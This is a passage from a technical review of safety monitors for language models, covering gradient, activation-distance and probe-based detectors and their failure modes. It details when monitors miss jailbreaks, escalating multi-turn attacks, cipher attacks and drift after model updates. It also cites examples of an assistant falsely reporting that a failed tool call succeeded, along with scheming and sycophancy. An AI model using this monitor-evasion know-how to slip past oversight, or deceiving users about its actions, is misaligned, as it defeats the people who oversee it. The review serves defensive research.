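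Across 12 image classifiers, the Mahalanobis detector missed an average of 37.2% of foreign images with raw vectors, 36.0% at unit length and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. The rule for choosing $\beta$ therefore improves on unit length by less than one percentage point on average, but it can avoid the extra misses that unit length causes in some models. For one large vision transformer, the detector missed 25.3% with raw vectors, 28.2% at unit length and 25.3% with the chosen $\beta$. For a version of the EVA02 model, however, it missed more with the chosen $\beta$ (39.5%) than at unit length (38.2%).

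A safety monitor that stores only safe examples could use the same procedure, because the procedure needs no unsafe data. But Janiak and colleagues tested it only on images. A value of $\beta$ that suits the safe data may also suppress a difference in length that would have revealed an unsafe input.

### A monitor that kept only direction

Discarding vector length can make a monitor worse than useless. TERMon (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026), a monitor for image classifiers on small devices, computes eight summary numbers for each image. They include the average brightness, the largest activation at one layer and the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the classifier is.

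The first version of TERMon turned these eight numbers into a short binary code with a method called SimHash. Each bit records on which side of a random plane through the origin the vector lies:

$$b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_i \cdot x > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $w_i$ is a random vector. Multiplying $x$ by ten does not change any bit, so the code depends only on direction.

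The classifier had learned to recognise animals and vehicles, and the foreign images were photographs of house numbers. The direction-only version flagged 0.27% of the foreign images and 0.71% of the normal ones, so an alarm was weak evidence that the image was normal. Sateesan and Dushku attribute this to the loss of vector length. The code was also very coarse, at only 24 bits, so the result does not isolate the effect of length.

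The final version keeps the values and checks whether each of the eight numbers lies within its normal range for the predicted class. It flagged 13.6% of the house numbers and 1.03% of normal images, a clear improvement, though it still misses most of the house numbers. It also flagged an average of 88% of images when random parameter errors had seriously reduced the classifier's accuracy. Such errors tend to produce unusually large activations, which a direction-only code can easily miss.

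A monitor that keeps magnitudes can still miss anomalies if it combines them badly. At a 1% false-positive rate, the standard deviation of the input, one of the eight numbers, caught 82.4% of images with severely altered contrast. A Mahalanobis distance over all eight caught only 27.6%, because seven nearly normal values diluted the one abnormal value.

Sateesan and Dushku also give a real example of how AUROC can mislead. Output entropy separated house numbers from normal images with an AUROC of 0.836, but it caught only 2.8% of the house numbers at a 1% false-positive rate.

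### Short gradients when the model is ready to comply

Gradient monitors that use "Sure" as the target reply face a further risk, which follows from the way the gradient starts. The error signal that enters the network from the output is the weighted sum of vocabulary vectors described earlier. With $p$ for the probability of "Sure" and $v_j$ for the vocabulary vector of another opening $j$, it equals

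$$\delta = (1-p)\left(\sum_{j \neq \text{Sure}} q_j v_j - v_{\text{Sure}}\right).$$

The $q_j$ are the probabilities of the other openings once "Sure" is excluded. For a given prompt, every parameter's gradient is proportional to the size of this error signal, so the factor $1 - p$ scales the whole gradient. At $p = 0.95$, the gradient is a twentieth as long as it would be at $p = 0$ with the same $q_j$.

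A successful jailbreak can make the model likely to begin its response with "Sure". The gradient is then short, and its direction depends on how the model divides the small remaining probability among other openings.

Extend the earlier example, with its perpendicular vocabulary vectors, by two successful jailbreaks. If the vocabulary vectors have length 1, the similarities to the error signal of a refused unsafe request are:

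| New prompt | Probability of "Sure" | Other opening | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe request that the model refuses | 0 | "I" | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| Harmless question | 0 | "Here" | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Successful jailbreak A | 0.95 | "I" | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Successful jailbreak B | 0.95 | "Here" | 0.05 | 0.5 |

With the dot product, both jailbreaks score far below the harmless question. With the cosine, jailbreak A perfectly matches the unsafe reference, while jailbreak B scores the same as the harmless question. The two jailbreaks differ only in the remaining 5% of probability. Small changes in wording that hardly affect the model's reply could therefore change the cosine greatly.

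This prediction comes from the formula, not from measurements on a safety monitor. Chang and colleagues offer some indirect support. Their search returned fewer relevant passages for the most common facts, and they suggest that the model learned these facts early, so their gradients became smaller, though they also mention flaws in the data as a cause. GradSafe's weak result with "I" as the target, described earlier, also fits the prediction.

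GradSafe and GradCoo both ignore the length of the new prompt's gradient, so they avoid the problem with the dot product. But they still depend on the gradient's direction, even when the gradient is short. Flagging short gradients would not solve this, because a harmless prompt may also produce one if the model is just as likely to begin its answer with "Sure".

The version of GradSafe for dialogues uses a longer target reply, with a separator marker after "Sure". A model likely to continue with a full answer would assign that marker a very low probability, so the marker's part of the gradient could remain large even when the "Sure" part is tiny. The total gradient would no longer be short, but much of its direction would reflect the high probability that the reply continues, which harmless prompts also produce.

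To test the prediction, a researcher could sort successful jailbreaks by the probability of "Sure" and check whether the monitor's recall falls as that probability rises. The researcher would have to keep the target reply and the reference prompts fixed.

### Metrics that combine length and direction

Some newer metrics for comparing texts use both properties. Parupudi (2026), in *Magnitude Matters*, proposes two, called overlap similarity and hyperbolic tangent similarity:

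$$\text{OS}(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - |x \cdot y|}, \qquad \text{HTS}(x, y) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{2\,x \cdot y}{\|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2}\right).$$

Overlap similarity and hyperbolic tangent similarity are both lower when two vectors differ in length. If two vectors point in the same direction but one is twice as long, their cosine similarity is 1, while their overlap similarity is 0.67 and their hyperbolic tangent similarity is 0.66. The published formulas add a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid division by zero.

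Parupudi tested the metrics on sentence pairs with four embedding models. The metrics reduced squared error on paraphrase and inference tasks but did not significantly improve results on two tests of finer differences in meaning. None of these experiments involved a safety monitor.

Lower squared error may not matter for a monitor. If all vectors have unit length and the cosine is $c$, the two metrics become $c/(2 - |c|)$ and $\tanh(c)$. Both increase with $c$, so they rank inputs in the same order as the cosine, and a monitor with a suitably adjusted threshold would make the same decisions. If the lengths vary, a very short gradient gets a low score, as it does with the dot product. A gradient one twentieth as long as the reference has an overlap similarity of only 0.05, even if it points in exactly the same direction.

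### Which cases each metric tends to miss

In the table, "formula" means the weakness follows from the mathematics under the conditions described above, and "image classifiers" means researchers have measured the weakness in image classifiers.

| Metric | Unsafe cases it tends to miss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with unsafe references | Short vectors, possibly including gradients of jailbreaks that the model is ready to obey | Formula |
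| Cosine with unsafe references | Cases that differ from safe ones only in length | Formula |
| Absolute or squared cosine | Cases that only the sign separates from safe ones | Formula |
| Cosine of coordinate-wise absolute values | Weak similarities spread over many coordinates | Formula |
| Overlap or hyperbolic tangent similarity | Vectors much shorter or longer than the unsafe references | Formula |
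| Euclidean distance from safe references | Short vectors, if safe vectors are long | Image classifiers |
| Mahalanobis distance, raw vectors | Short vectors, if the origin lies close to the safe data | Image classifiers |
| Mahalanobis distance, unit length | Cases that are unusual only in length | Formula |
| Length of the refusal-loss gradient | Jailbreaks that the model obeys every time | Formula |

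## Activation monitors that measure distance from safe examples

A monitor that stores only safe examples needs no samples of future attacks, which nobody could collect. In tests on language models, distance from the safe examples ranks most unsafe cases above most safe ones. This is better than expected by critics who argue that distances between points with thousands of coordinates are all nearly equal, so an unsafe activation should be hardly any farther from the safe examples than a safe one is. At low false-alarm rates, however, these monitors still miss a large share of unsafe cases, and they often flag harmless but unfamiliar text.

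### Why distances stay informative

Chen and colleagues at ETH Zürich start from the linear representation hypothesis, under which a language model represents each concept as a direction and builds each activation from a small number of these directions. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the concepts as separate features. Chen and colleagues add that similar inputs activate mostly the same features, a property they call local sparsity. For example, answers to algebra problems might share features for equations and numbered steps, and recipes might share others. Within either group, most of the 16,384 features would stay at zero and add nothing to the distances.

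To check this, they sorted safe examples into clusters and counted how many principal directions account for 90% of the variance in each. When they used only the features most often active in a cluster, the median was 22 directions in Llama-3-8B, 20 in Qwen3-8B and 17.5 in gpt-oss-20B. With all clusters and all 16,384 features together, the counts were still only 72, 43 and 78. The effective dimension was low even without clustering, which weakens the objection. Part of the further drop within clusters occurs because each cluster's count considers only 50 to 400 features.

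### Results on six models

The main version of the monitor uses one mask $M$ for all clusters, made up of the 25 to 400 features (depending on the model) that are most often active in safe data. If $z$ is the sparse vector of the new input and $\mu_c$ the nearest cluster centre, the score is

$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in M} |z_j - \mu_{c,j}|.$$

A second version learns a separate mask for each cluster. On four of the six models, it also slightly adjusts the autoencoder for each cluster. The score is the autoencoder's error in rebuilding the activation through the mask.

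Chen and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of each model's reply. They collected about 206,000 safe examples per model, built the monitors from 80% of them and kept the rest for testing. The unsafe cases were harmful requests, hateful language and eight kinds of adversarial attack. The table gives AUROC, followed by recall at a 5% false-positive rate. The supervised probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples.

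| Model | Shared mask | Learned masks | Plain Mahalanobis distance | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.91 / 68% | 0.90 / 69% | 0.89 / 46% | 0.99 / 96% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.94 / 46% | 0.91 / 45% | 0.91 / 41% | 0.97 / 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.92 / 43% | 0.92 / 58% | 0.91 / 46% | 0.99 / 96% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.90 / 54% | 0.92 / 72% | 0.84 / 42% | 0.99 / 95% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.86 / 26% | 0.90 / 64% | 0.90 / 64% | 0.98 / 94% |
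| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.76 / 29% | 0.79 / 36% | 0.76 / 26% | 0.98 / 88% |
| **Average** | **0.88 / 44%** | **0.89 / 57%** | **0.87 / 44%** | **0.99 / 93%** |

The probe has a moderate lead in AUROC, but at a 5% false-positive rate it misses 7% of unsafe cases, while the learned masks miss 43%. On average, the shared mask catches no more unsafe cases than plain Mahalanobis distance. A Gaussian mixture, which fits several overlapping groups to the ordinary activations, had an average recall of 56% without any autoencoder or mask. Chen and colleagues argue that every successful method must exploit local sparsity, if only implicitly. That claim is hard to test, and the mixture reached its level of recall without searching for sparse features.

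All the monitors that use only safe data would probably perform worse against a new attack than they did in these tests. The safe examples included harmless items from the same benchmarks as the unsafe ones, as well as the models' refusals of the same kinds of attack, and an operator facing a new attack would have neither.

Chen and colleagues also chose settings such as the mask size by AUROC, which requires unsafe cases to compute. For Qwen3-8B with 100 clusters, reducing the mask from 200 features to 50 lowers the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.378, which is worse than guessing.

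### What the mask and the distance contribute

Removing the mask lowered AUROC by 0.12 on gpt-oss-20B and by 0.09 on Gemma-4-26B, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four models. Giving each cluster its own mask of frequently active features lowered average AUROC on the five larger models from 0.904 to 0.790, although this seems the most direct way to use local sparsity. The drop may occur because the scores then add up different features in different clusters, so a single threshold suits them less well.

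The researchers also compared three distances for sorting the safe examples into clusters. Hamming distance counts the features that are active in one vector but not the other, so it ignores how strongly they are active. The other two were $L_1$ and $L_2$, which do take strength into account. These are the AUROC values:

| Model | Hamming | $L_1$ | $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.785 | 0.817 | **0.914** |
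| Llama-3-8B | 0.860 | 0.914 | **0.937** |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.902 | 0.882 | **0.915** |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.897 | 0.839 | **0.900** |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.731 | **0.776** | 0.762 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | **0.759** | 0.748 | 0.745 |

$L_2$ performed best on four models, but the comparison for gpt-oss-20B is uneven because $L_2$ had a mask of 50 features, while the other two distances had masks of at least 100. With masks of at least 100 features, $L_2$ reached only 0.851 on that model, well below Hamming distance. For the final score, $L_1$ and $L_2$ gave similar AUROC values, at most 0.035 apart on any model. Mahalanobis distance within each cluster was worse than both on four of the six models, probably because the clusters hold too few examples for a reliable covariance matrix, but it was the best of the three on Gemma-4-26B.

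Chen and colleagues conclude that unsafe inputs differ from safe ones more in how strongly features are active than in which features are active. In the median cluster of every model, the typical active features of safe and unsafe inputs overlapped by at least 94%. However, this figure covers only features inside the mask, the ones most often active in safe data. A feature that only unsafe inputs activate would fall outside the mask, so it would neither affect the overlap nor raise the score. Removing the mask rarely improved AUROC, so excluding such features probably made little difference on these test sets, but it could matter for a new kind of attack. The comparison of final scores also leaves out Hamming distance, and including it would have tested the conclusion directly.

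### How many safe examples the monitor needs

A theorem in the same study shows that, given enough safe examples, the fitted shared-mask monitor makes nearly the same decisions on new safe inputs as an ideal version fitted to the whole population of safe inputs, apart from errors in the clustering. Under some further conditions, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of clusters times the number of features that vary within a cluster. Finding the right mask takes a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features. Going from 16,384 features to 268 million would raise that number by about 70%.

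A large number of coordinates therefore does not make it much harder to learn what safe data look like. But the theorem also requires that the least frequent feature inside the mask be active clearly more often than the most frequent one outside it. If the gap is one percentage point, the guarantee requires about 1.1 million safe examples for 95% confidence, roughly seven times as many as the monitors had. The monitors may work with fewer examples, but the guarantee would not apply. It also does not cover recall because, as Chen and colleagues point out, local sparsity alone does not imply that unsafe inputs lie far from safe ones.

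### Harmless text from new domains

Chen and colleagues then added two kinds of harmless text that the monitors had never seen, a sentence-completion benchmark and ordinary requests for help. At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, the shared-mask monitor flagged between 12% and 92% of the new texts, depending on the model. AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On the three models where AUROC was below 0.5, a randomly chosen harmless text was more likely than not to score higher than an unsafe one.

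The problem arises partly because scores have different scales in different clusters. In Llama-3-8B, the common threshold lay above every safe score in 71 of 98 clusters and below the median safe score in seven others. Unsafe inputs were also spread unevenly, as would be expected if some centres were hubs. In each model, half of these inputs fell into two to nine clusters. The new harmless texts were concentrated in different clusters.

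This separation allowed Chen and colleagues to correct each cluster's scores with a multiplier and an offset, which they fitted using 1% of the unsafe cases and 1% of the new harmless texts. AUROC rose to at least 0.96, and the monitor flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless texts. Even with about ten labelled examples of each kind, AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.89. But 1% of the unsafe cases is roughly 3,100 labelled examples, so the corrected monitor no longer relies on safe data alone.

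### The MOOD benchmark

Existing safety classifiers, or guard models, are hard to test fairly on unfamiliar failures because their training data may already include most known failures. For their benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 labelled conversations that exclude seven kinds of failure. They used a language model to check samples of the training data for the excluded failures.

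To the guard model's score they added a Mahalanobis distance from safe conversations:

$$S = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda\, d_M.$$

They chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the unfamiliar failures did not influence the choice. The table gives recall for Gemma 2 9B at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
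|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Deception about missing or failed functions | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hidden function calls | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| **Published average** | **38.8%** | **44.8%** |

The published averages include the familiar conversations. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 38.1%. The gain also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. At a 0.5% false-positive rate, average recall rises by only 1.2 percentage points, while at 2% it rises by 12.2 points. (These figures come from a separate table, which lists 43.1% instead of 44.8% for the combined monitor at the 1% rate.)

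Even the combined monitor misses nearly all of the function-calling deception and insecure code. In one example, a function call to add a task to a to-do list fails, and the assistant tells the user that it succeeded. Training on related unsafe examples helps more here than measuring distance from safe ones. When Feng and colleagues added the hidden function calls to the guard model's training data, its recall on missing or failed functions rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. Its recall on insecure code was still only 1.9% after training on all six other kinds.

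The distance in MOOD also benefits indirectly from unsafe examples. Feng and colleagues compute the mean and covariance from safe conversations but take the activations from the guard model, which has learned to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones. With activations from the original Gemma model, average recall was 39.4%, barely above that of the guard model alone.

### False alarms on Swahili

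MOOD includes 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the combined monitor flagged 98.4%. After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the safe examples, the combined monitor's rate fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

The covariance matrix can explain why so few examples make such a difference. Suppose that Swahili text shifts activations by $\Delta$ along a direction in which other safe conversations have a variance of $v$. This adds $\Delta^2/v$ to the squared distance. If Swahili conversations then make up a small share $\varepsilon$ of the safe set, the variance along that direction rises to about $v + \varepsilon\Delta^2$, and the contribution becomes

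$$\frac{\Delta^2}{v + \varepsilon \Delta^2} < \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

If 20 of the 40,000 conversations were in Swahili, a contribution of 10,000 would fall to about 1,670. The same change makes unsafe Swahili conversations look less unusual. MOOD has no test set of unsafe Swahili conversations, so the unchanged recall does not rule out new misses.

### Failures along the safe-unsafe axis

Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a Qwen2.5-32B guard model along their main principal directions to find out why distance helps with some failures more than others. Familiar conversations fell mostly along a single line, which they call the safe-unsafe axis. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay along the same line and had the smallest relative gains in recall, 12% and 7%. The gains were probably small because moving towards the unsafe end raises both the guard model's score and the distance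 from the safe group, so the distance adds little new information.

Function-calling deception and insecure code lay far from the axis and had the largest relative gains in recall, but these gains are misleading because the guard model had caught almost none of these cases. Recall on insecure code, for example, rose from 0% to 3.2%, which is an infinite relative gain. In percentage points, recall rose by 22 for jailbreaks, 19 for scheming, and about 6 each for sycophantic and controlling replies. It rose by less than that for insecure code and both kinds of function-calling deception.

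It is unclear why the monitor misses most failures that lie far from the axis. The weight $\lambda$ may be too small for distance to trigger an alarm by itself, and the published results do not show how Mahalanobis distance performs without the guard model. Feng and colleagues also suggest that a model's representations can lose distinctions that were irrelevant in its training data. A new kind of failure could then produce activations that look familiar.

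### Monitors that also store unsafe examples

A monitor with both safe and unsafe examples can ask which group an input resembles more. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, do this with vectors from a separate sentence encoder instead of the monitored model's activations. They first train the encoder on labelled pairs, so that two harmful texts or two benign texts get similar vectors and mixed pairs get dissimilar ones. They then cluster each class and store the cluster centres as prototypes. If $d_h$ and $d_b$ are the cosine distances to the nearest harmful and benign prototypes, the score is

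$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d_h - d_b)/T}},$$

where $T$ controls how sharply the score changes. Only the difference between the distances matters. Distances of 0.05 and 0.10 give the same score as 0.90 and 0.95, so a text unlike either class gets no special treatment.

On data similar to what it was built on, the monitor missed 5% to 7% of harmful prompts in two collections, 10% of cipher-based jailbreaks and 23% of unsafe question-answer pairs. Its false-positive rates were between 5% and 15%, far above the 1% in MOOD. When Qiu and Li tested each version on the other datasets, it missed 26% of harmful examples on average, compared with 17% for an ordinary classifier using the same encoder. Its false-positive rate was lower, at 33% compared with 47%. The monitor missed the most, 58%, when it was built on question-answer pairs and tested on adversarial prompts.

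Qiu and Li also trained the encoder to form more distinct clusters within the harmful class, but this did not always improve detection. On one collection, it moved harmful and benign texts closer together and lowered AUROC from 0.986 to 0.961.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, compare activations with both groups while the model is writing its reply. They found that jailbreak prompts often look benign, but that the activations drift towards the harmful region as the model produces the harmful answer. Their reference set contains 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. At each of eight layers, the monitor computes

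$$r = d_{\text{benign}} - d_{\text{malicious}},$$

where both terms are squared Mahalanobis distances to the group means. It smooths this score over the latest tokens, averages it over the layers and pauses the reply if the result stays above a threshold for three steps in a row. A language model then judges whether the text is really unsafe.

If both groups had the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the score would simplify to

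$$r = 2x^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{malicious}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}) + \text{constant}.$$

If the two groups shared a covariance matrix, the comparison would be a linear classifier, and an activation could move arbitrarily far from both groups in many directions without changing its score. TrajGuard fits a separate covariance matrix to each group, so distance from both can affect the score, but not necessarily toward an alarm.

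In tests with twelve kinds of jailbreak on four models, TrajGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 52–75% to 2–10%. It was weakest against requests written in cipher and against DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested fictional scenes. On Llama-3.1-8B, the cipher attack succeeded 20% of the time without a defence and 14% with TrajGuard.

The judge also contributes to these misses. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a model trained on such attacks, the miss rate fell from 14% to 6%. The new judge sees only replies that the distance score has already flagged, so the original judge must have let many of these attacks through. A judge is still necessary, because without one the false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 18.4%. Liu and colleagues warn that specialised fields such as medicine or law, and future attacks, may require new reference examples.

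A monitor can also store both safe and unsafe examples and flag inputs that are far from both groups. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu et al., 2025) measures the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt to the mean of each group and takes the smaller one. If that distance is large, the system treats the prompt as unfamiliar and uses it to update its classifier. The method recognised 95.5% of prompts from ten kinds of jailbreak as unfamiliar and wrongly flagged about 3.5% of familiar prompts. But the training had used 17,176 other jailbreak prompts to teach the model what unfamiliar inputs look like. The test also contained no unfamiliar harmless prompts, so it could not show whether the method raises false alarms like those on Swahili text.

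## When a monitor misses unsafe cases without any warning

A monitor fails silently when it gives an unsafe case an ordinary score. An operator soon notices a monitor that flags 98% of Swahili conversations, but a silent failure can go unnoticed indefinitely. It can happen because the unsafe input resembles ordinary traffic in the vectors that the monitor compares, because the designer set the threshold on data unlike ordinary traffic, or because somebody changed the model after the designer stored the references.

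### GradSafe on whole conversations

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* tests GradSafe on conversations in which the user spreads a harmful request over several turns. The researchers kept GradSafe's scoring method but built a new unsafe reference for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the monitor only the user's turns, so that it could act before the model replied. They scored each conversation with a sliding window of one to seven turns and kept the highest window score. Another version scored all the user's turns as one text.

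The attacks were 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. The researchers first compared them with 183 harmless conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about topics such as cooking and travel. They then used 2,000 real harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of chat logs. These 2,000 had the same mix of lengths as the attacks.

With three-turn windows, GradSafe had an AUROC of 0.98 against the synthetic conversations but only 0.76 against the real ones. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of these alarms were correct, because the researchers deliberately left a few jailbreak attempts in the WildChat sample. The synthetic conversations were also shorter, mostly two turns, so they had fewer windows and fewer chances of a high score. But the version with a single score per conversation also flagged about 91% of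 the real ones, so the number of windows cannot be the main cause.

An operator would notice this failure at once and raise the threshold, which would make the monitor start missing attacks. With the threshold set to allow 10% false alarms on real conversations, the monitor catches 40% of the attacks using three-turn windows and 51% using single turns.

### Attacks that score below ordinary traffic

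The researchers also generated attacks with Crescendo, an automated method that starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates. It succeeded on 149 of 200 harmful objectives. The table compares these 149 conversations and the human-written attacks with real harmless conversations. Recall is measured at a 10% false-positive rate, so random guessing would catch 10% of attacks.

| Turns scored together | Human-written, Llama: AUROC / recall | Escalating, Llama: AUROC | Human-written, Qwen: AUROC / recall |
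|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.810 / 50.8% | 0.502 | 0.561 / 14.5% |
| Two | 0.787 / 42.3% | 0.365 | 0.564 / 14.3% |
| Three | 0.761 / 40.0% | 0.305 | 0.573 / 12.9% |
| Seven | 0.736 / not reported | 0.301 | 0.555 / 10.1% |
| All | 0.738 / 32.0% | 0.316 | 0.591 / 9.7% |

When the monitor used windows of two or more turns, successful escalating attacks usually scored lower than ordinary conversations. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because a threshold low enough to catch most of these attacks would flag an even larger share of ordinary conversations.

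Conversation length may account for part of the result. The escalating attacks had a median of three user turns, while many WildChat conversations had seven or more. If all window scores were independent draws from one distribution, the highest of three would exceed the highest of seven only 30% of the time. But the AUROC was also low (0.316) when the monitor scored all turns together, so there must be another cause.

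### Dilution or missing content?

The paper attributes the weaker results with longer windows to dilution by harmless turns, which add gradient unrelated to the unsafe reference, as in the earlier arithmetic for a harmful request inside a long document. The human-written attacks on Llama fit this explanation. In conversations with at least seven user turns, the AUROC was 0.86 for one-turn and two-turn windows and 0.74 for all turns together.

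On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scoring all turns together gave the highest AUROC, and the researchers conclude that the dilution explanation does not extend to this model. But recall on Qwen falls steadily as the windows get longer, as it does on Llama. All the Qwen results are close to chance, so they are weak evidence for or against the explanation. They do show that the same procedure can produce a useful reference for one model and a nearly useless one for another.

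Escalating attacks probably score below ordinary traffic because the unsafe content is missing from the text that the monitor reads. The users' turns in these attacks are neutral and formal, and the harmful material appears in the model's replies. Dilution cannot explain the low scores. Adding harmless text should pull an attack's score towards those of harmless conversations, which would lower AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it. Even single turns, which have no surrounding conversation to dilute them, had an AUROC of only 0.502.

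Llama Guard 3, a text classifier with no reference vectors, did even worse on the same turns, with an AUROC of 0.14 to 0.19. This supports the explanation, although Llama Guard was also weak on the human-written attacks. Monitoring the replies may not be enough either. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examined five escalating conversations and found that the activations of the harmful reply lay closer to benign examples than to harmful ones.

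Three attempts to repair the monitor did not raise its AUROC. Correcting each score for the surrounding conversation lowered AUROC from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72. Removing directions common in harmless conversations lowered it from 0.78 to 0.70 in a smaller test, probably because the unsafe signal shares those directions. Building the reference from multi-turn attacks gave 0.75 instead of 0.78, but that test had only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, too few to tell whether the difference was real.

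### Probes that learn phrasing instead of harm

An unsafe input can also look ordinary because the monitor learned the wrong difference between its safe and unsafe examples. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same collections. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts, HarmBench and AdvBench, the 14 probes caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts.

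The researchers tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful words in the prompts and keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When a language model reworded these prompts, the false-alarm rate fell to 17% or less.

A probe that relies on phrasing will also miss harmful prompts that are phrased differently. In this experiment, the harmless training examples were instructions, while one of the harmful training sets was made up of questions. Harmful instructions may therefore have looked harmless to the probe, which would explain the near-zero recall. The models did contain the information needed to recognise harmful prompts, since three of them identified at least 96.5% of those in the two unfamiliar collections when asked directly.

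A monitor that uses stored examples has the same weakness, because the difference between the average safe activation and the average unsafe one reflects every way the two sets of examples differ, including phrasing, length and source.

Some probes detect more than wording. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. On prompt types held out of training, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, which contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, their lead was smaller in some cases, ranging from 0.03 to 0.20.

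### Thresholds set on the wrong data

A badly chosen threshold can make the same probes miss unsafe prompts without any warning. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. They still ranked OR-Bench prompts somewhat correctly, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84, but the toxic prompts scored lower than XSTest's unsafe ones. If a service received such prompts, its operators would see few alarms and could mistake that for a lack of unsafe traffic.

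Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found the opposite error: probes flagging safe prompts. A threshold set to flag 5% of benign prompts from one collection flagged 27% of the safe prompts in XSTest. When they moved the probes to a different language model, the rate was 31%.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) audited how well activation monitors work at a fixed threshold. In one test, an AI agent read a tool result that contained a planted instruction, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. One version had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but with a threshold meant to allow at most 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

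Part of the gap comes from what counts as a false alarm. Each case consisted of ten attempts, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted against the monitor. If each safe attempt had an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, a case with ten of them would raise one with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40.$$

The threshold therefore has to be much stricter for cases than for single attempts. A monitor that takes the highest score over many turns of a conversation also requires a much stricter threshold.

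Thresholds set to flag 10% of safe cases were also inaccurate. In the test, two other versions of the monitor flagged 18.7% and 20% of safe cases. Gao calculated that a rate of 18.7% or more would occur about 0.2% of the time if the test cases and the cases used to set the threshold came from the same distribution. The two sets therefore probably had different distributions, although both came from the same benchmark.

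### Frozen probes after a model update

A monitor can also become outdated while its traffic stays the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes. Each probe detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or requests that a model should refuse. The paper tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe type, update, layer and random selection of training examples.

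Some updates used quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices. QLoRA does this on a quantised model.

| Update | Test cells | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
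| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

These 2,520 cells are not independent. Merging a LoRA update hardly changes the model's behaviour, so the two LoRA rows largely repeat each other, and probes from the same model share most of their data. The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is still large and held in both models.

AUROC understates how much worse the probes perform after a model update. Across all updates, the median loss for the harmfulness probes was only 0.024 in AUROC, but 10 percentage points in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Measuring recall at a fixed false-positive rate means resetting the threshold for the updated model, so an operator who keeps the old threshold could lose more.

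### Why a stored reference faces the same risk

Duan tested trained probes, not stored references, but an update affects both in the same way. Suppose it changes every activation from $x$ to $Ax + c$, where $A$ is a matrix and $c$ a constant shift. The dot product with a frozen reference $r$ becomes

$$r \cdot (Ax + c) = (A^\top r) \cdot x + r \cdot c.$$

The monitor now behaves as if it compared the old activation with a different reference, $A^\top r$, and added $r \cdot c$ to every score. The same equation applies to a linear probe, with its weight vector in place of $r$. If $r \cdot c$ is negative, every score falls and the old threshold misses more unsafe cases, even if the ranking of the scores is unchanged. A monitor that measures distance from safe examples is more likely to fail noticeably, because a large shift moves all inputs away from the stored examples and causes false alarms.

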